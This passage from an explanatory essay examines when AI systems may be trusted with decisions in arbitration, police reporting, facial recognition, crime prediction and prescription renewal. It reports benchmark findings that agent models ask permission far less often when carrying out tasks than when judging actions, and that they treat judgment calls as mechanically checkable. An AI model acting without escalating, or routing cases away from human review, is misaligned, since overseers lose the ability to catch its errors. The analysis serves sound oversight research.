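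By contrast, a California law signed on September 30, 2026 forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The American Arbitration Association had opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, and by July its platform had stopped offering binding AI arbitration in California. An arbitrator who signs an AI draft unread has delegated the whole decision, and one who rewrites it completely has arguably delegated none of it, but the law doesn't define how much reliance between those extremes counts as delegation.

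The plaintiff in *LaPaglia v. Valve* accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. A Canadian court has set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance in an award with no obvious error, such as an invented case.

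### Police reports written from body-camera audio

Report writing has the most settled standards of three police tasks that departments have given to AI. Officers broadly agree that a report should include who did what, when and where, and a supervisor can check much of it against a recording. Officers use judgment when they explain why a situation looked dangerous or suspicious.

Axon, which sells most American police their body cameras, launched a report-writing tool called Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative with bracketed gaps for details that the officer has to fill in or delete. The officer then edits and signs the report. Axon lets departments add obvious errors to the drafts to check that officers are reading them, a safeguard that would suit arbitrators too.

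A draft based on audio omits anything nobody said aloud. If a driver nods when an officer asks to search the car, the transcript contains only the question. The microphone can also pick up irrelevant speech. In Heber City, Utah, where police were testing two report-writing tools, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. An officer would catch that error but could easily overlook a remark attributed to the wrong person.

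Axon promoted Draft One as a way to save time, and police in Fort Collins, Colorado, reported spending 82% less time on reports. *No Man's Hand* (Ian Adams and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial covering 755 reports by 85 officers at a medium-sized department, found that officers who used the tool were not significantly faster. A comparison of about 6,000 reports over a full year had the same result. Officers may have used the time they saved on typing to check the drafts, which would be reasonable.

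The main evidence on the quality of AI-assisted reports comes from Axon itself. In a blind comparison, its reviewers rated these reports as good as or better than officers' own on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. A report can score well on all five and still be wrong about what happened. Measuring accuracy would require checking each statement against the recording and the officer's memory.

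Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, announced in September 2024 that they would not accept police reports written with AI. They worried that officers would miss small errors and then swear to them, and gave the example of a report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. A defense lawyer could use such a mistake to attack everything else the officer said.

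The legal scholar Andrew Ferguson raised a deeper objection in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*. Courts often judge a stop or a use of force by what the officer perceived at the time, and the report is the main record of those perceptions. If a model writes the first draft, the officer may come to remember the incident in the model's words. Checking the draft against the video wouldn't reveal this, because the video doesn't show what the officer was thinking.

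Utah and California passed laws in 2025 on police reports that contain AI-generated text. Utah requires a notice on the report, and the officer must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. California also requires a notice and a signature, and police there must keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on.

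Keeping the AI's draft makes it possible to check the officer's review. Under California's law, a defense lawyer may be able to compare the draft with the final report and ask the officer why a sentence changed, or why a wrong one didn't, while under Utah's the lawyer knows only that AI wrote some of the report. Draft One originally discarded its drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that an Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for customers.

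### Facial recognition

Matching two photographs of a face has a right answer, so researchers can measure how often software gets it wrong. In 2018, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of about 12 million people, down from 4% in 2014.

Those searches were for people who were in the database. A detective with a blurry picture of a thief doesn't know whether the thief is in the database. If the thief isn't, every face the software returns belongs to someone else, and a larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike. So the more important error for an innocent person is a false positive, where the software returns a match for someone who isn't in the database.

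False positive rates can vary widely between groups. In December 2025, the British government published tests of the software that police used to search their national database. At one of the lower settings, the software produced false positives in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women, the rate was 9.9%.

Police could reduce these errors by requiring a closer match. They did so after learning of the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The Guardian reported in 2025 that police leaders reversed the change after forces complained that they were losing leads. Researchers could measure how many false matches each setting would produce, but not how many were acceptable in exchange for a useful lead. Police leaders made that decision, and they were not the people likely to be misidentified.

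Live facial recognition, which compares passersby with a list of wanted people, has a better record in London. The Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10, or about one in 200, were false. Eight of the 10 people misidentified were Black. The sample is too small to establish a bias, but it justifies looking for one.

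Even after a correct match, an officer still has to decide whether there is enough evidence for an arrest, because the person may have been near the shop without stealing anything. That decision is an open-ended judgment, and most of the documented failures happened at this step.

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. Software had matched a dim surveillance image to his old driver's license photo. Police then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor, who had watched the video but hadn't seen the theft, and she picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The lineup added little to the software's match, because the software had already searched for someone who resembled the man in the video, and a person comparing the same images was likely to choose him as well. The FBI made a similar mistake with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint,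 when each new examiner knew what the previous one had concluded.

The Washington Post (2025) counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. It also found 15 departments that had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence. The true number of wrongful arrests is unknown, because many departments don't tell defendants that they used the software. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran.

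In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based on facial recognition alone, or on a lineup that follows directly from a match. This is a written rule that an auditor can check. Requiring a second piece of evidence helps only if that evidence doesn't depend on the match. New York's police, for example, already had a policy that a match isn't enough for an arrest, but in April 2025 they arrested Trevis Williams (no relation) after a victim picked him from a photo lineup that followed a match. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described.

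### Crime prediction and the forces that dropped it

Software that predicts crime has the weakest standard of the three. Police can compare a forecast with later crime reports, but those reports partly reflect where officers patrol. Police also disagree about what a forecast is for, since a department might use it to make arrests, deter burglars or send social workers.

In early randomized trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, George Mohler and colleagues (2015) found that an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed its forecasts were associated with a 7.4% fall in crime. Several of the researchers had a stake in PredPol, which sold the algorithm. The research organization RAND ran a trial of a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no significant effect on property crime.

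Departments later abandoned these systems for different reasons:

| Place | What it dropped | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, 2018 | PredPol | Police thought the forecasts were good but couldn't show that they reduced crime |
| Chicago, 2019 | A list of people at risk of being involved in shootings | RAND found that people on an early version were no less likely to be shot, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting |
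| Los Angeles, 2020 | PredPol | The police chief cited the budget; an inspector general had been unable to establish whether it worked |
| Santa Cruz, California, 2020 | All predictive policing | The city council banned it over concerns about racial bias |

Only Chicago's decision followed a study that had looked for a benefit to the people on the list and found none. In Kent and Los Angeles, nobody could tell whether the system worked, even after years of use. Such uncertainty is to be expected when a task has no dependable outcome to count, but it was also a failure of planning. Either force could have kept some districts off the system for a year and compared victims' burglary reports there with those in districts that used it. Such reports depend less on patrols than drug arrests do.

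In 2023, the news organization The Markup examined 23,631 of PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100, under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type. This is the most quoted evidence against PredPol, but it is easy to misread. Each prediction covered a small area during one shift, and burglary is rare enough that even an excellent forecast would usually miss. A fairer test would compare the hit rate with that of an experienced officer choosing the same number of places. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the predictions, so the system didn't help them, regardless of its accuracy.

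Crime prediction continues in Britain, where Amnesty International UK reported in 2025 that 32 police forces had used software to predict where crime would happen and 11 had used it to predict who would commit it. The British government wants a detailed crime-prediction map by 2030. The European Union has banned predictions that a particular person will offend if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits, but the ban doesn't cover forecasts about places.

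### Who agreed to the system

The two companies in an AI arbitration can accept a decision that nobody can prove correct. They know that the award will come partly from software, either can refuse, and the loser can leave AI arbitration out of its next contract. Their consent gives them a reason to accept the award even though it doesn't make the award accurate, much as people accept the result of a coin toss they agreed to.

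Robert Williams had no such choice, because he didn't know that Detroit police had searched for his face and couldn't have asked for a detective instead. People who are policed can agree to a system only collectively, through city councils and legislatures, and the most heavily patrolled neighborhoods may be outvoted. Police therefore need stronger evidence of accuracy than arbitrators do, along with rules that let a defendant find out what the software did, such as California's requirement to keep the first draft.

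Arbitration could lose this advantage. The association expects its AI arbitrator to expand eventually into areas such as consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government. Many workers and customers already accept arbitration by signing standard contracts they can't negotiate. If those contracts also specified the AI process, an employee could be bound by its decision even though she had agreed to the process only by taking the job. The current rules let the responding party refuse the AI process after a claim arrives, and keeping that right would matter more to her than to a construction company with its own lawyers.

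## Whether these measures could decide what AI is allowed to do

Most patients and suspects can't refuse an AI system the way a construction company can, so someone has to decide for them how much the system may do. A test based on expert agreement, outcomes and written protocols could inform that decision.

### A gate for renewing a blood thinner

Renewing a blood thinner takes both routine look-ups and medical judgment. Suppose a state health agency wants to know whether AI may do it.

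The agency first checks whether clinicians agree. It collects 400 past requests, 300 drawn at random and 100 chosen because something about the patient had changed, such as a new ulcer or failing kidneys. Three clinicians who don't work for the AI's maker each read every complete file alone, without seeing any AI output, and decide whether to renew, refuse or ask for more information. At ten minutes a file, this takes the three of them 200 hours in total. A few months later they read 50 of the files again, which shows how often each clinician reaches a different decision on the same file.

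Because most requests are proper, the agency looks at refusals separately and calculates how often a second clinician refuses when the first does:

agreement on refusals = 2 × both refuse / (2 × both refuse + only one refuses)

In both of the imaginary clinics used earlier to explain kappa, doctors agreed on 85% of requests. By this formula, they agreed on 84% of refusals in the first clinic and 40% in the second. If the minimum were 80%, the first clinic would pass and the second would fail. The agency has to set that minimum by judgment, not calculation, because it depends on how much disagreement the agency thinks patients should have to bear.

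Next, the agency checks the reference standard against outcomes. The clinicians discuss the files they disagreed on and settle on provisional answers. The agency then opens the hospital records for the following 90 days, which none of the clinicians had seen. A bleed doesn't prove that renewal was wrong, since some patients bleed on the right drug at the right dose. But if the clinicians had agreed to renew for patients who had just started a painkiller, and many of the bleeds happened to those patients, the clinicians probably overlooked a danger.

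A randomized comparison between AI and ordinary renewal would be better evidence, but it would have to be large. If 5 in 1,000 patients normally have a serious bleed within 90 days and the two methods are equally safe, the agency would need about 12,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 7.5 in 1,000.

The protocol lists the ordinary steps and the exceptions. A case goes to a doctor if there are signs of bleeding or any of the other warnings that Utah's AI office listed for apixaban, if a kidney test is missing, or if the protocol doesn't cover the situation. Two pharmacists then sort the same files into "renew" and "escalate". If they disagree on many files, the exceptions need clearer wording.

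The agency can now choose how much to delegate to the AI. If the agency has only a usable protocol, the AI could draft renewals for a doctor to sign. If agreement turned out to be poor, the AI would only advise until someone found out why. It could act alone only if all three conditions held, and only in cases the protocol covers.

*AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) uses a similar rule for accepting work that people produce with AI. Four critical conditions must each reach a minimum score, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. If none has failed but at least one score is unknown, the result is "not established".

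The AI must also show that it can do the work. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, rates a system "unproven" on any type of task it has never done, however capable it is elsewhere. The system advances only on evidence from lower levels of autonomy. The framework also limits autonomy according to how serious mistakes would be. A well-defined, easily verified task that AI has mastered reaches tier 4 if errors are easy to correct, but only tier 2 if they could cause serious legal, financial or physical harm. That limit may be too blunt for eye screening, where a missed case is serious but the patient is due for another test in a year.

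### Five tasks

The table applies the three conditions to five tasks. "Missing" means nobody appears to have published the figure. The last column assumes the AI has separately shown it can do the work.

| Task | Experts' blind agreement | Outcomes | Protocol with exceptions | Level supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal grading | High overall, weaker at the referral boundary | Yes, from years of patient follow-up | Yes | AI acts, people audit |
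| Prescription renewal | Missing; Utah compared doctors with the AI | Missing; nobody routinely links renewals to hospital records | Partly; some exceptions depend on tests the AI can't see | AI drafts, a doctor signs |
| Documents-only contract dispute | Missing | Rare; arbitrators seldom learn whether they were right | Partly; the contract settles some points but not others | AI drafts, an arbitrator signs |
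| Cockpit procedure | Manuals give the answer, but agreement between observers is missing | Yes, from flight recorders | Yes, but the checklist may not fit the emergency | AI proposes each step, a pilot confirms |
| Judging police force | Missing for trained reviewers | None that shows whether force was reasonable | Partly; departments' policies differ | AI advises, on facts only |

Four of the five tasks have no figures on agreement, although these are the easiest figures to collect. AI researchers often leave them out too. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement, though some of those 26 had no human ratings to compare.

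Parts of a task can also go to different levels. In a contract dispute, software can calculate the interest on a late payment, and anyone can redo the sum. It is much harder to check whether a cracked floor counts as defective work. People already divide tasks this way. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes nine teachers who delegated lesson planning. Eight of them limited AI to formatting or making suggestions on the plan's objectives. Another teacher let AI write whole question papers because he could check each one against the textbook.

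Dividing the task would also let AI do part of the work in reviewing police use of force. Software could measure the seconds between a warning and a shot, and a reviewer could confirm the figure from the recording. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the officer waited long enough.

### Consistency where experts disagree

The gate keeps AI from acting alone where experts disagree, and that may be where people need it most. Suppose five judges would sentence the same defendant to 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 years, and software trained on their decisions would give 7. If the right sentence is 5 years, the judges' squared errors average 12 and the software's is 4. If the right sentence is 12 years, the figures are 33 and 25. The difference is always 8, because

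judges' average squared error = squared error of their average + variance of their sentences

By this measure, the software does better than a randomly assigned judge, whatever the right sentence is. One of the five judges may still do better than the software, but the defendant can't choose that judge. A defendant assigned to the judge who gives 11 years could reasonably complain that the court had waited for its judges to agree before using the software.

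The arithmetic holds only if there is a right answer and people's answers can be averaged. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether a chatbot must announce that it is an AI, and there is no useful midpoint between their answers. If the five judges disagree about what punishment should achieve, a sentence of 7 years needs as much justification as any other. Software would also apply the judges' shared mistakes to everyone. If all five were too harsh on young offenders, every young offender would be sentenced too harshly, with no chance of getting a more lenient judge.

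So the reply depends on why the experts disagree. A consistent AI could well do better than clinicians who contradict themselves when they reread a file. But if experts differ on principle, the AI has to follow somebody's view, and someone with authority has to choose whose view that is.

Sometimes a standard is easy to settle. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) describes using AI to find papers on how waste heat and city climates affect each other. The AI found many plausible papers, but the researchers couldn't judge them because they hadn't defined feedback clearly enough. They then limited the search to papers that gave a feedback parameter or enough numbers to derive one. They could settle the standard themselves because it was their own review, but a company that sells sentencing software doesn't have the authority to settle the standards for sentencing.

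### Shared mistakes and thresholds that people learn to pass

Experts can agree and be wrong, as forensic dentists were about bite marks. A carelessly designed gate would also have approved tight blood-sugar control in intensive care.

Requiring the right outcome, which in that case was survival, would catch some errors of this kind but not all. Experts can also agree because they all saw the same flawed information. Three clinicians may all approve the renewal, for example, because the file they read is missing the latest kidney test. People already work under some mistaken standards. A hospital system using AI could correct a mistake everywhere with one update, but until then the AI would repeat it wherever the system used it.

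A company with money at stake will also look for ways to pass, such as choosing the most favorable statistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether comments in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed 84.7% of the time. Kappa for these judgments was 0.12, which by convention is "slight" agreement, but another statistic, Gwet's AC1, was 0.81, or "almost perfect".

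Both statistics use the same formula but estimate chance differently. The figures imply that the scientists rated about nine in ten comments correct. Kappa treats most matches on such a common answer as luck and puts chance agreement at about 83%. AC1 puts it at about 17%:

kappa = (0.847 − 0.826) / (1 − 0.826) = 0.12

AC1 = (0.847 − 0.174) / (1 − 0.174) = 0.81

A company that needed 0.80 could report whichever figure reached it. The agency can prevent this by choosing the cases and the statistic before anyone has results, and by publishing how many times the experts agreed on each answer.

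Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha for ratings that decide whether a company may release an AI system, but warns that such thresholds may become "compliance checkboxes". When he and three AI models judged whether each of the 55 papers had used a suitable measure of agreement, their alpha was 0.54, below even the 0.67 he proposes for exploratory work. He advises people who miss a threshold to define more precisely what they are measuring rather than change the threshold. That is sensible when the definition is vague, but when experts disagree on principle, making it more precise means choosing one side's view.

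### Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer

A doctor who reviews an AI's draft may agree with it because it is right or because they read it before forming their own opinion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled excerpts from community conversations by theme, some with an AI model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions worked no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted them. When the researchers used this group's labels as the answer key, the model's score went up.

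These were crowd workers doing subjective work, but professionals can be swayed too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced ones. Real systems make far fewer mistakes, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens at work.

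A trial in ordinary care was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show what they would do if it gave them a wrong suggestion.

Who reviews the AI's work also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with more negative attitudes toward AI were more accurate at checking its labels. They caught more bad labels, though they also wrongly changed more good ones. The result is tentative because over half of the participants hadn't answered the questions about attitudes, but it is still a reason not to let the AI's maker choose all the reviewers, as happened with the doctors in Utah's first published results.

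The gate measures agreement before any AI is involved because later measurements are hard to interpret. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labeling ambiguous video agreed more when they saw the same AI suggestions (0.67 rather than 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The suggestions may have removed trivial differences in timing, or people may have just followed them. An agency that first measured agreement after its doctors had worked with AI for a year would have the same difficulty interpreting the result.

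### Values, and people with no professional to ask

Measuring a disagreement about values can make a political choice look technical. Suppose 90% of police instructors agree that the force in a set of videos was reasonable. The gate would treat the standard as settled, even though nobody had asked the people who live where the videos were filmed.

For such tasks, the agency should publish the results for each group of reviewers and leave the decision to a council, legislature or court. If a city then decides, for example, that officers must give a warning before using a Taser whenever they safely can, reviewers can check whether an officer gave one, though they may still disagree about whether it was safe to.

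Caution also harms people. In the earlier example of eye screening, an AI exam would catch about 44 of the 50 people in 1,000 who need a specialist. If those 44 followed up as often as the young patients in the later trial, about 28 would see one. If clinics instead referred everyone to an eye doctor who never missed a case, but only 22% went, the doctor would find 11. These rates come from different groups of patients, so the comparison is only an illustration, but it shows how a less accurate exam can help more people if more of them get it.

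*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) notes that diagnosis by phone app may hold promise for poorer countries and remote areas. A fair rule for permitting AI would compare it with the care people would otherwise receive, which may be none. That comparison can justify accepting a less accurate system, but not skipping the follow-up, because a patient with no doctor has nobody to notice the AI's mistake.

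### Whether an AI can tell when to ask

All of this assumes that the AI will escalate the cases it shouldn't decide. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes the arrangement as a "delegation envelope". An institution approves rules in advance instead of approving every action. The AI acts when an action is clearly within the rules, asks when it is on the boundary, and escalates or stops when it is outside. The required confidence rises with the possible harm:

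act only if P(the action meets every condition) ≥ a threshold that rises with severity

An AI might need to be 90% sure before moving a file to the trash and 99.9% sure before renewing a blood thinner. The formula is only as reliable as the AI's estimate of that probability.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how well AI models judge when to ask. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent could move a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Three computer-science students labeled 156 scenarios by whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

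The students' alpha was 0.44 across the four responses and 0.54 on the simpler question of whether to act. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, but they were divided, for example, over whether an agent asked only to look for conflicts in a calendar could go ahead and move a meeting. The models almost never moved it. Three students can't represent all users, but even for files and calendars they had no settled standard for when an agent should ask.

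The test also shows how a good score can mislead. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for risky words. It matched the students' majority more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule's answer changed in only nine of 48 pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action.

Every model also asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging an action described to it. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed best with the students, asked in 47.5% of cases when judging actions and 4.2% when carrying out tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear. A regulator should still test escalation by watching the AI work, since its answers to written questions may make it look more careful than it is.

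Models did much better with written rules. When a policy stated exactly when to ask, three models made the right decision 97% to 100% of the time. This is a good reason to write as many exceptions as possible into the protocol rather than leave them to the AI's discretion.

Some exceptions, though, need judgment to apply. A fixed check can establish whether a company kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure was "adequate". Rhodes asked four AI models to sort 832 conditions like these by whether a fixed check could settle them. On obvious cases, agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, was 0.92 to 0.99. On the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, it was 0.20 to 0.50.

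No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o wrongly called only 1% of the judgment conditions checkable on the legal texts, but 71% on the rules for a working credit agent, the highest rate of the four models. All four made this mistake more often on the agent's rules than on the legal texts. It is the dangerous kind of mistake, because a case that looks checkable is never sent to a person. For example, one rule told the agent not to record a customer's consent unless the customer had explicitly given it. This can look checkable because the record has a consent field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so the field can't confirm that the customer consented.

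Asking another AI to confirm the sorting didn't solve the problem. Rhodes wrote checks for the conditions and compared their results with an AI judge's verdicts. Conditions whose checks matched the judge more often were hardly more likely to be ones a fixed check could settle. The credit agent's rules included only 24 judgment conditions, so the percentages are rough, and the four models are old. But a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse, wrongly calling 92% of those conditions checkable. For now, people should do this sorting when they write the protocol.

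*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) suggests a further safeguard of sending a case to a person when several AI evaluators disagree about it. That would catch some errors, but the paper's medical example shows what it could miss. Even years after taking the chemotherapy drug bleomycin, patients can suffer severe lung damage from the oxygen levels routinely used under anesthesia. If an old page of the record mentions the drug once and every evaluator overlooks it, they will all agree that the patient is fit for surgery. Auditors therefore need to read some complete records from cases that the AI did not escalate.

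### How delegation can erode the evidence

An AI could pass the gate and then gradually make the gate's measurements less useful. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau explained how this might happen in medicine. If an AI always recommends the same drug for a type of cancer, doctors stop collecting evidence on whether radiation would work better. If a new scanner produces sharper images, developers need experts to label them, but by then few doctors may still read scans. A doctor who overrides a machine with a better record also takes a legal risk, so even the remaining doctors may stop disagreeing with it. Froomkin and colleagues claim only that people might be unable to tell whether quality had fallen or could have been better, not that it must fall.

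Delegating the work to AI could make all three signs less reliable. Experts who trained with the same AI might agree because they had learned its habits. Records would show the results of the AI's choices but little about the alternatives, which is the selective-labels problem again. Protocols might stop improving, because people often discover exceptions by doing the work, as the neonatal nurses did when they learned to spot infections early.

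The evidence on lost skill is mixed. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies without AI before and after their clinics introduced AI software that highlights growths. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the software was introduced and 22.4% after. The study had no comparison group and covered only three months before and three months after, so the patients in the two periods may have differed.

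A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterward. The odds of finding one could have fallen by as much as 24% or risen by as much as 12%. A modest loss is therefore still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate, a 31% fall in the odds, looks unlikely for these doctors. The comparison is inexact because the Polish study counted adenomas rather than polyps of at least 5 millimeters.

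Froomkin and colleagues considered several remedies, including a control group of patients treated without AI, rival systems built in different ways, and a permanent corps of expert auditors. A control group would be hard to justify if the AI were clearly better. The health agency could avoid much of that difficulty by having doctors decide a random 5% of renewals before seeing the AI's answer, then comparing the two before anything goes to the pharmacy. Patients would benefit from both opinions, doctors would stay in practice, and the agency would have new decisions that the AI hadn't influenced. If two doctors decided some of the same cases separately, the agency could also measure their agreement again each year and after every major change to the software or protocol.

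The agency could also use the same sample to decide when to withdraw the AI's permission. If the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month, doctors would check 500. Suppose 1% of renewals normally contain a serious error, so doctors find about five a month. The agency could decide in advance to return the AI to drafting if doctors found ten or more in one month. That would happen by chance about one month in 30. If the true error rate doubled, the agency would detect it this way in roughly half of all months. In each month it didn't, about 190 serious errors would go unnoticed among the 9,500 unchecked renewals. For a blood thinner, the agency might want a larger sample.

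Someone independent also has to look at the whole record. According to Sánchez, hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial sepsis-prediction model before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians couldn't have worked out these error rates themselves because they saw only one alert at a time.

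Froomkin and colleagues preferred to change malpractice law so that good practice required a doctor's meaningful participation, and admitted that this would be expensive. Keeping the option to withdraw permission from an AI is expensive too, because withdrawal works only if people can take the job back. At ten minutes each, checking 500 renewals a month would take about half of one doctor's working time. Taking back all 10,000 would require about ten doctors, and the agency would have to know where to find them.
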